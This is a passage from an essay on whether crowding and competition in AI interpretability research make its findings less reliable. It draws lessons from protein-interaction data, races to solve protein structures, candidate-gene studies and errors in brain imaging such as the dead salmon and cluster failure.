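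The effort needed to check results also matters. Improving on a rushed protein structure usually requires a new experiment, while an interpretability result can often be rerun on a computer if its code is public. The automated checker in *The Story is Not the Science* took 3.35 hours on average to examine a human-written code repository. Catching every careless lab that gets lucky would require replicating every published study several times, which Smaldino and McElreath consider implausible. That no longer seems implausible, at least for simple reruns of interpretability code.

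Growth should therefore improve reliability if negative results are visible, teams use methods with different weaknesses, and careful or second-place work earns enough credit that people do it. Without these conditions, additional teams mostly produce more results that are positive by chance, and easy checks will catch only the errors that appear when someone reruns the same code.

### How well these models describe interpretability

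Ioannidis's formula assumes that each team runs one test with a known false-positive rate, α. Interpretability researchers often run no significance test, and α is unknown unless someone has calculated how often the method would give a positive result by chance. In *The Story is Not the Science*, only 60% of the human-written repositories passed the check on statistical significance, and none of the replication or open-ended research tasks did.

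The formula still applies to a single researcher, who has the same chance of a lucky result from n analyses as n teams have from one each. If someone tested all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at α = 0.05 for a role that none of them plays, about seven would appear to play it. Statisticians usually correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists developing such methods for screening thousands of neurons as work still to be done.

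Besides the heads, a researcher chooses the prompts, the layer of the network to examine and the metric, usually without telling readers what the alternatives would have shown. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of layer can matter. It applied several interpretability tools to models trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. One tool, the logit lens, converts a layer's activations directly into guesses about the next word. At layer 7 of a 16-layer model, it detected almost nothing, and the single exception was about ten times weaker than the results at layers 14 and 15. Steering, which alters activations to change what a model does, worked better in the middle of the network for one family of models and in later layers for another. Someone who examined only one layer could have honestly reported either success or failure, depending on the layer.

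This kind of freedom corresponds more closely to the bias term u than to the number of teams. Mahale connects it to psychology, where researchers showed that undisclosed flexibility lets an analyst present almost anything as significant. He also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores depend partly on how the researcher chose to measure faithfulness. In 2005, Ioannidis had already cited artificial intelligence methods as an example of techniques that are still experimental, in areas where people report only the "best" results. If u is large in interpretability, the field could have been unreliable even when it was small, and growth would only have made the problem more visible.

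*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates estimation errors, such as those from testing many components without correcting for multiple comparisons, from the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. Better corrections and larger samples reduce estimation error, but they can't show which explanation is right when several agree on all the data. The paper argues that the chance of finding a false explanation that fits grows with the number and complexity of the explanations under consideration. Ten teams could then each find a different circuit with an excellent score. Counting positive results would be misleading, because the teams would have confirmed that the behaviour has a circuit without agreeing on which one.

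*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses the assumption that every claim is either true or false. That assumption also fits interpretability badly. The Mary-and-John result was largely right about which heads were involved but wrong, or at least incomplete, about what they did, so a single probability of being true doesn't describe it.

The racing model fits in some respects. Experiments on small public models take few resources to start, so several people are likely to be working on any promising idea. When a company releases a new model or tool, everyone who wants to study it can begin on the same day. Both conditions increase the pressure to publish early. In Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, researchers also gain more from many quick studies than from a few careful ones when each study takes few resources. But both models assume that researchers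 lose credit when somebody else publishes first, and Hill and Stein assume that rivals work in secret. Interpretability researchers have often posted early results on blogs and forums, where competitors can see them and choose a different question. This should weaken the race, though it also circulates unfinished work.

Copied methods may be the explanation that best fits interpretability, because many people are new to the field and learn from recent papers, beginners' guides and shared code. AI research agents could make the copying more exact. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that designs and runs interpretability experiments using a library of 32 methods, with notes on the strengths and limitations of each family of methods. If many researchers relied on one such library, a flawed default setting could affect many studies, which would then appear to confirm one another. However,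 a correction to the library would reach every later study that used it, much faster than a generation of students could learn better habits.

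## Measured effects of popularity and competition in other sciences

Some of the best evidence on whether crowding makes findings less reliable comes from molecular biology. Its laboratories publish huge numbers of results of the same type, such as "protein A interacts with protein B", and researchers can check many of them against measurements that do not depend on how popular a protein is. This has let them test the models' predictions that repeated testing fills the literature with false positives that arose by chance, and that competition makes scientists hurry.

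### Popular proteins and unconfirmed interactions

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used a text-mining program to extract 62,864 statements about 30,446 different protein interactions in yeast from the titles and abstracts of papers. These papers typically reported small experiments on a few proteins. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann then looked for each interaction in data from four high-throughput techniques, which test nearly all possible pairs of proteins at once.

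These large experiments probably produce more errors than a careful small one, but their error rate should be the same for obscure and famous proteins, because no team is competing over a particular pair. If they confirm a smaller share of the published interactions for famous proteins, the cause must be in the literature or in the proteins themselves.

The high-throughput data confirmed only about 17% of the statements. The other 83% may still be true, because high-throughput techniques can't detect some kinds of interaction that papers describe, such as a protein acting on the stretch of DNA that controls a gene. Random pairs would have matched less than 1% of the time, so the comparison is still informative.

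Pfeiffer and Hoffmann modelled the probability w that at least one technique confirms an interaction as

ln(w/(1 − w)) = a + b ln(PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the numbers of times the two proteins appear in the literature. A negative b means that the published interactions of popular proteins are less reliable. They estimated b with every statement as a separate case, and again with every interaction as one case, however many papers reported it. They also used a smaller set of statements that experts had compiled. The last column below converts each b into the change in the odds of confirmation when both proteins appear ten times as often.

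| What counts as one case | Cases | b | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement found by text mining | 62,864 | −0.020 | −9% |
| Statement compiled by experts | 6,494 | −0.08 | −31% |
| Interaction found by text mining | 30,446 | −0.20 | −60% |

The two text-mining results fit the earlier calculation for many honest teams. A single statement about a popular protein is only slightly less reliable than one about an obscure protein, but a list of everything reported about the popular protein is much less reliable. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann estimate that the effect of repeated testing is about ten times as large as the drop in reliability for single statements. They find even the smaller effect disquieting, because researchers who hunt for significant results could have produced it. The tenfold ratio applies only to the text-mined data, since the drop for single statements was four times as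 steep in the set compiled by experts.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann also give a rival explanation, that some of the unconfirmed interactions may be true but minor. A well-studied protein has many known partners, and some may interact with it only under special conditions that the large experiments did not reproduce. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann still think the effect is too large to neglect, since the probability of confirmation fell by about half for popular proteins. But nobody knows how many minor interactions there are, so the size of the drop doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers may also move on to less plausible partners after testing the obvious ones, which would produce more false positives even if nobody became careless.

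The same data show a benefit of repeated study. The large experiments confirmed 8% of the interactions that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, but up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. A one-off claim about a famous protein therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim that many papers have repeated.

### Races to solve protein structures

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann could not observe whether anyone had rushed. Hill and Stein came closer with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. To work out a structure, a scientist typically grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive records several measures of how well this went. One is the resolution, which is similar to the sharpness of a photograph. Another is how well the model predicts data that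 the scientist set aside, about 10% of the total. A third is how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these into a quality index, which doesn't depend on how important the protein is or how often people cite the paper.

They studied 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure released for each. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting how many citations the resulting paper would receive. The prediction used facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. It was rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

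Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, leaving out the publicly funded groups described below. The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race (about 10% compared with 6%), meaning that a second team had already deposited its own structure when the first team's came out. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom quarter.

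Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10%, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of the consortia's structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so the consortia had less reason to worry about a rival publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should decline by the same amount in both groups as a protein's potential rises.

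Quality fell by roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the consortia and by a further 0.4 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the additional 0.4 to competition and consider it a conservative estimate, because the consortia may also have competed a little. For the least promising proteins, the two groups did work of similar quality. The consortia also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time. The comparison between the two groups is the most convincing part of the study, but the consortia worked on smaller, simpler proteins, and adjusting for size may not remove every difference.

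In a more direct test, scientists who were actually in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were almost the same quality as those nobody raced for. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that the late-stage races visible in the archive are a poor measure of that fear. They instead used whether a protein came from humans, which made a race 3.3 percentage points more likely. On this measure, the additional competition lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The method assumes that human proteins have worse structures only because more people compete over them, which is hard to establish.

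Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied what they told structural biologists about a hypothetical project. They contacted just over 3,000 people and received 309 complete responses. Respondents who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a medium-impact journal. In a separate question, respondents who were fairly confident of having a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those fairly confident of having none. An index of planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower with a rival, but plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones were 5–10% lower. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would do fewer checks.

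A wider version of the survey, sent to nearly 100,000 researchers in fields ranging from ecology to optics, drew 8,237 responses. These respondents also planned to finish sooner when they had a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. But a project's expected prestige affected the perceived chance of a rival much more in structural biology than in other fields, so the tendency to hurry the most important work most is probably weaker in those fields.

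### How much of the lost quality came back

Other scientists later solved many of the rushed structures again, and Hill and Stein estimate that this recovered about 75% of the lost quality. An improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years. Drug designers might have had to wait in the meantime, because they need high-resolution structures. About 35% of the first structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a proposed resolution standard for drug design.

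Most of these repairs required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per structure, researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these repeat experiments since the archive was founded in 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The higher figure includes all 54,816 repeated structures, whether or not they improved on the original. The lower one includes only the 18,963 that met the strictest definition of an improvement, so it is probably the better guide. Even that figure may overstate the damage from racing, because scientists could have improved some structures with better equipment, however carefully the first team had worked.

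Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding these races. A scientist who announced that they had crystallized a protein could usually expect others to let them solve its structure first. Hill and Stein report that the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Growth may therefore harm quality by breaking down customs that only a small community can maintain. The models in the previous section do not include this effect.

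### Who confirms a claim

The yeast data suggest that a claim becomes more credible when many papers repeat it. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found that for claims about drugs and genes, it also matters who wrote the papers. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a human gene (roughly, how actively cells use it) with a robotic screening programme's measurements of the effects of nearly 20,000 compounds. They counted a claim as replicated if the screen showed an effect in the same direction.

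The published claims replicated 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random matching. The rate rose to 60% when Danchev and colleagues considered only effects that were consistent across the screen's different cell types, doses and durations. Within this set, the claims with the strongest support, which had about seven confirming papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than chance. Claims with little support, nearly all of them from a single paper, replicated 19% more often than chance.

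Some of this difference existed before anyone repeated the work. The first papers on claims that later gained strong support had a replication rate of 72%, compared with 60% for claims with little support. True claims are easier to confirm, so they are confirmed more often.

Danchev and colleagues also measured how centralized the research community was for each of 2,493 claims supported by several papers. A community is centralized if a few authors wrote most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication were 64% lower for claims from the most centralized communities than for claims from the least centralized. Claims also replicated more often when the papers supporting them shared fewer authors or methods. Widely supported claims from centralized communities were only about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper.

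Pairs of papers with shared authors agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without shared authors. Researchers may be reluctant to publish results that contradict their earlier work, but even without such reluctance, a laboratory that uses the same cells and equipment would get more consistent results.

The study can't show that centralization causes bad results. Outsiders may have tested a false claim, found nothing and published nothing, leaving only its original proponents writing about it. The claim's weakness would then have caused the centralization. Either way, repeated papers from the same circle of authors provide less assurance than their number suggests.

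### Attention in large fields

An independent check also has to reach readers, which may be harder in a large field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, its data include the number of papers published, how unequally citations were distributed, and how stable the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was.

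They found that large numbers of new papers reinforced the established ones instead of replacing them. In large fields, new papers had difficulty getting published, read and cited unless they referred to work that was already widely cited. The few that became famous rarely did so by gradually accumulating attention. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes a plausible reason: researchers with too much to read judge new papers by comparing them with existing paradigms, so novel ideas have difficulty getting noticed.

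Citations measure attention rather than truth, and the established papers in a large field could all be correct. But if some are wrong, a paper refuting them would have to compete with thousands of others for readers, while researchers kept citing the originals.

Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's supplement that they can't rule out another explanation, in which time causes both the growth and the concentration of citations. A young field may explore many directions until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attract more researchers. In that case, concentrated citations would be a sign that the field had matured, and limiting its growth would not bring new ideas forward.

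### How often findings fail without a boom

A failed replication is not in itself a sign that too many people rushed into a subject, as SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows. As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The papers came from 54 well-known journals in subjects from economics to education, and the researchers did not select them for being on fashionable topics.

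Only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples can't explain most of the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But some shrinkage was inevitable because the project tested only positive results, which are more likely than average to be overestimates.

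A subject in which half the findings fail may therefore be no worse than ordinary social science. To blame popularity, researchers would have to show that, under the same test, claims about popular subjects fail more often than claims about unpopular ones, as Pfeiffer and Hoffmann tried to do. In SCORE's replication study, Tyner and colleagues did not investigate why some claims failed, so the study doesn't show that popularity is harmless.

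It can also be unclear whether a claim has failed to replicate. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. According to van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a claim replicated, and about 95% of the claims in SCORE had only one replication. When they pooled each original result with its replication, between 59.2% and 81.3% of the pairs still showed evidence of an effect, depending on the method.

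SCORE also ran less demanding checks, summarized in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When the original data and code were available, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. These rates fell to 11% and 38% when researchers had to reconstruct the data from public sources. In another study, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, each using a method of their own choosing, and 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion. Results on the checks were only weakly related to one another.

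### What carries over to interpretability

Rushed work should be easier to repair in interpretability than in structural biology. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If the survey's author had rushed and covered only half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work. An interpretability paper with public code is often more like the bird survey, because another researcher can add new prompts or a missing control to the existing experiments. Such repairs need not cost $120,000 or take three years.

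However, structural biologists could tell which structures needed improving. A drug designer can look up the resolution of a protein structure and see that it is too low. The closest equivalent for a circuit is a faithfulness score, but the Mary-and-John circuit scored higher than the full model on exactly the sentences that its supposed algorithm could not explain. Without a reliable measure of quality, a flawed interpretability result could remain in use for years, even if rerunning it would take an afternoon. Rerunning the original code also tests only whether a result reproduces, and SCORE's findings suggest that this is weak evidence that the result would hold up in a new model.

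Hill and Stein expect their results to apply in fields where researchers agree on which projects are important, where they lose a lot by finishing second, and where quality improves steadily with effort. More effort probably improves interpretability papers, since researchers can use extra weeks to test rival explanations. But interpretability researchers seem to agree less about what most needs explaining than structural biologists did, who had a well-defined set of unsolved proteins. Interpretability researchers should therefore spread over more questions and race each other less often, except when a new model or tool attracts many of them at once.

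The work of Danchev and colleagues suggests a simple precaution for readers of interpretability papers, which is to count independent confirmations instead of papers.

It may be possible to measure the effect of popularity on interpretability research without an agreed score for quality. The high-throughput experiments on yeast had many errors, but they were useful because the errors did not depend on how famous a protein was. Researchers could similarly apply one fixed set of tests to a large sample of published claims, some about heavily studied models and some about neglected ones, and compare the failure rates. The tests could be imperfect as long as they were equally error-prone for both groups. That could be hard to achieve, because a tool tuned on GPT-2 small may work better there than on a model that few people have examined.

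## How candidate-gene research and brain imaging went wrong and recovered

The genetics of common diseases and the imaging of human brains both grew quickly and produced many findings that later did not hold up. Both fields then changed how they worked, so their histories show what a correction involves and how long it takes. A study of an earlier boom, in cancer research, helps explain why so many people joined these fields.

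### How a research bandwagon forms

In the 1970s, some American cancer researchers began to argue that cancer arises when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who interviewed and observed American cancer researchers until 1986, argues in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) that this theory spread so fast because it came in a package with standard tools for copying, moving and reading DNA.

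The tools had once required rare skill, but by the early 1980s a newcomer could follow a printed manual of recipes and order the materials by post. One laboratory got so many requests for its DNA probes (short pieces of DNA that locate a gene) that a technician worked full-time making and sending them. From the theory, the newcomer knew which genes to study and how to interpret the results. One researcher described the work as finding a protein, cloning its gene and sequencing it, for which money was always available. He added, "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information."

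The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, and their funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others already had.

None of this made the findings false, and oncogenes are now part of textbook biology. Fujimura explains why a field grows, not whether its results are correct. One senior scientist told her, though, that beginners avoided the hard fundamental problems and produced superficial work because they needed quick data to win grants. Fujimura leaves open whether other bandwagons depend on similar packages.

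Candidate-gene research and brain imaging both had such a package. Their tools were easy to use, and their theories suggested a similar study for every pairing of a gene with a disease or a brain region with a mental task. But the standard procedures gave newcomers little warning that a positive result might be due to chance.

### Candidate genes

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and the alternative versions are called variants. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that seems biologically relevant to a condition and check whether one of its variants is more common in people who have the condition. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. One of the gene's variants, 5-HTTLPR, was relatively easy to measure because it is a large stretch of DNA. It became the most studied variant in depression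 research.

*Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a small candidate-gene study that compared 40 people with chronic fatigue syndrome to 42 without it. The researchers tested nine variants of one gene, and four passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. None would have passed with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and none of the four replicated in UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people.

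The samples were also far too small to detect effects of realistic size. In a later study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest link to depression changed the odds of having it by only 4.4%. Researchers would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 0.05 threshold. The median sample was 345 in a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on how genes and environments interact. A study of that size can detect such a small effect only if chance exaggerates it, so its positive results will be either false or inflated.

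When early findings failed to replicate, researchers could try another variant of the same gene or propose that the original variant mattered only in some environments. In the early 2000s, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short form of 5-HTTLPR. By 2018, more than 8,000 publications had cited their paper. The idea that a gene's effect could depend on the environment was reasonable, but it gave later researchers many more ways to get a positive result. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of one branch of this work, notes that studies of such interactions often had modest samples and flexible analyses, with several outcomes and environments to choose from.

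In the review of 103 studies, 96% of new findings were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Failed replications had larger samples than successful ones. Pooling the published results could not settle whether the findings were real, because unpublished results would still be missing. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, and that seven of the 26 genes with pooled analyses appeared significant.

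### A large test of 18 depression genes

In 2019, a team of geneticists avoided the problem of unpublished results by using raw data and the results of whole-genome scans. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for links to depression, preregistered their main analyses, and then tested the genes in several samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people.

Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measured depression crudely or ignored the environment. The team therefore used several definitions of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether childhood trauma, recent traumatic events or poverty changed a variant's effect.

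Earlier research on 16 of the genes had focused mostly on one variant in each. The team ran about 40 tests on each of these variants but corrected only for the number of variants, which made a positive result easier to get. With roughly 640 tests at a threshold of 0.0031, about two should have passed by chance. Only one did, and that variant changed the severity score by less than 2%. No test for an interaction between a variant and the environment passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One gene, DRD2, was linked to depression in one of the two main datasets but not in the other.

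Poor measurement does not explain these results. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66% in the same data, so the questionnaires could detect a real influence. The team also simulated effects large enough that a study of 1,000 people would detect them half the time. Their own study would almost certainly have detected such effects even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been assigned at random.

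As with depression, *A Re-evaluation of Candidate Gene Studies for Well-Being* found little support for 41 studies of well-being when it checked their variants in much larger samples. *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* (Pulit, Leusink and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier review in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and diseases or traits had replicated. Each link had more than two follow-up studies.

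### How genetics recovered

Genome-wide association studies replaced candidate-gene studies. They test variants across the whole genome without first choosing a gene. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, researchers proposed this design in 1996 but at first had to measure each variant separately, which limited them to a few thousand. Microarrays, chips that measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once, then made the design practical. The first influential result, in 2005, came from only 96 patients and 50 controls. This small sample was enough because the variant had an unusually large effect on an eye disease.

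Testing so many variants at the 0.05 threshold would produce a flood of false positives. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British collaboration, worked out a stricter threshold from the odds that a positive result is true:

odds that a positive result is true = (prior odds × power) / α.

This is Ioannidis's formula for a single team, rewritten as odds, with R replaced by the prior odds that a given variant matters. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains that the consortium put the prior odds at 1 to 100,000 and the power at 0.5, and wanted final odds of 10 to 1. These values give an α of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. At the usual α of 0.05, the same formula gives one true finding for every 10,000 false ones.

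Geneticists later settled on a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* describes as 0.05 divided by a million independent tests. A stricter threshold requires larger samples, and few laboratories could recruit enough people on their own. The British consortium brought together more than 50 research groups, according to *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*. It began work in early 2005 and published in June 2007. Nearly all of the 21 associations it reported have since replicated.

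That same month, a working group convened by two US research institutes published advice on what counts as a replication. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* reports that it became common for reviewers to ask for replication evidence. Journals also wrote the standards into their policies, though with some room for judgement. *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, 2012) sets out the rules of *PLOS Genetics*. The journal would require most studies that searched for genes to meet the strict threshold, "ideally" with an independent replication, and expected authors to share their data unless there was a compelling reason not to.

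Genome-wide studies produced much better results. They had found only seven variants linked to common diseases and traits by the end of 2006, according to Pulit and colleagues, but had found another 637 by 2008. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* reports that 155 of 181 attempts to replicate such findings in other Europeans succeeded. Most of the failures were expected given the limited sample sizes.

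The contrast with six out of 166 is slightly unfair, because most of the genome-wide findings had already passed a replication within the original study. Replication can also fail when a finding is true. The 2019 depression team tried to confirm the 16 strongest results from a genome-wide study in UK Biobank. Three passed, and the team had expected between two and seven because the effects were so small.

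### What chips did and what rules did

This recovery required cheap genotyping chips, which allowed larger samples and also gave researchers a way to correct for ancestry. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* points out that this correction is possible with genome-wide data. If patients and controls differ in ancestry, any variant that is more common in one population can look like a cause of the disease. A study that measures only a handful of variants can't detect this problem.

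There were only seven findings by the end of 2006, which suggests that chips alone were not enough. Larger samples, the strict threshold and the demand for replication all arrived at about the same time, so their separate effects are hard to measure. But two later episodes suggest that agreed standards mattered.

An old mistake returned to genetics with newer sequencing machines, although the field already knew how to avoid it. The machines could read almost every variant in a person's genome, including rare ones, but geneticists had no agreed standards for claims based on such data. Pulit and colleagues describe several claims that rested on very weak evidence. In one case, researchers examined a large family with many cases of multiple sclerosis and found a rare variant in 10 of 14 affected relatives and 28 of 60 unaffected ones. In a larger sample, the variant's frequency was 0.8% in patients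 and 0.6% in healthy people. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers still concluded that the variant modestly raised the risk.

The other episode is psychiatry's continued use of candidate genes. Flint and Munafò (2013), in *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics*, observed that candidate genes still dominated genetic studies of brain imaging years after the alternative became available. An expert panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health eventually advised researchers to abandon them, according to *Major Depressive Disorder*. The 2019 team searched publications up to 2016 and found that interest in candidate genes for depression had not declined.

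Geneticists who studied common diseases took about three years to recover after the first useful chips appeared, or roughly twelve years after the original proposal. Some psychiatric researchers kept using the candidate-gene method for at least another decade. Nothing forced them to stop, because the strict standards applied only to genome-wide studies and researchers could still publish small candidate-gene studies.

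### Brain imaging and the dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with brain activity. Software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for a response to a task, so a typical study may run over 100,000 tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that many early studies used a significance threshold of 0.001 for each voxel, which would let about 100 voxels pass by chance.

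In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, standard analyses found voxels in the fish that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which would have removed the effect.

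Edward Vul and colleagues criticized a different error in the same year. Some researchers looked for voxels whose activity correlated with a personality trait or another measure, then reported the average correlation in those voxels. This is circular, because they used the same data to choose the voxels and to measure the correlation. Suppose 25 people take part and no voxel's activity is actually related to the trait. A voxel then needs a correlation of at least 0.62, positive or negative, to pass a significance threshold of 0.001. About 100 out of 100,000 voxels will pass by chance, and the reported correlation will be above 0.62 even though the true one is zero. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in another.

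Both errors had simple remedies, but many researchers did not use them. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple tests. That period includes two years before the salmon demonstration, so the figure does not measure the demonstration's effect on research practice.

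### When the correction itself was faulty

Many researchers who did correct for multiple tests used cluster-based methods. Their software marked every voxel above an initial threshold, then tested whether a group of neighbouring marked voxels was larger than chance would produce. This test depends on how large chance clusters usually get, which the main software packages estimated from a mathematical model.

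Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested these estimates in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took real scans of people at rest and analysed randomly formed groups of them as if they had been doing a task. Since there was no task, any positive finding was false. Across three million such analyses, tests of individual voxels were, if anything, too cautious, but tests of clusters produced false positives far more often than the intended 5%, and up to 70% of the time.

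Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains that most clusters can be real even when there is a 70% chance that at least one is false. A study that found 20 real clusters and one false one would count as a failure in this test, although 95% of its clusters were right. News reports mistakenly took the 70% figure to mean that most brain-imaging results were wrong.

The paper had encouraged the alarm by seeming to question all of the roughly 40,000 published fMRI studies. NISOX's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), from Nichols's research group, withdrew that implication. The journal at first declined to print the correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact. Discover's later article *Cluster Failure* reported Nichols's estimate that about 10% of the studies were at high risk from the cluster problem and another 33% had not corrected for multiple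 tests. If he is right, about three times as many studies made the error illustrated by the salmon as were at high risk from the cluster problem.

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* also disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the cluster tests fail only when researchers set the initial threshold too low, and that this weakness was already well known. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) examined further task designs and sources of noise and stood by their conclusions. The critics' argument is a better defense of the mathematics than of the published studies, because a known weakness does just as much damage if researchers keep setting the threshold too low.

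The corrected text of *Cluster failure* says the problematic analyses probably cannot be redone and calls the field's archiving and data-sharing practices "lamentable".

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even a valid statistical test leaves many choices to the researcher, such as how to correct for head movement or how much to smooth the images. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task.

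*The Failure of Blobology* reports that 84% of teams answered yes to one question, but between about a fifth and two fifths did for five others. Someone who read a single paper on one of those five could therefore have found either answer, depending on which team wrote it. On some questions the teams nearly all agreed, with only 6% answering yes.

Yes-or-no answers exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two teams with almost identical brain maps can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The teams also submitted their full maps, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes ways of combining the results that other researchers have since developed using those maps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers share their complete analysis procedures and report several analyses of the same data.

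### What changed in brain imaging and what remains weak

Researchers can now check each other's work much more easily. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes how the organizers of the 70-team project released the scans in a standard file format on OpenNeuro, a public archive, along with a version prepared by shared software. Eklund and colleagues had also needed public scans, and enough computing power to run three million analyses. Cheaper computing and storage helped expose the errors, but researchers still had to agree on formats and choose to share their data.

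Technology has done less to increase sample sizes in brain imaging, because scanning still costs about $1,000 an hour. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median sample in OpenNeuro studies was 23 people in September 2021. The researchers used three unusually large datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to test studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in abilities or mental health.

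In the most carefully cleaned data, from 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01 in size. Only 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest one that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, chance can easily move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two small studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same link. Only about 5% of significant findings replicated at sample sizes below 500, compared with 25% at nearly 2,000.

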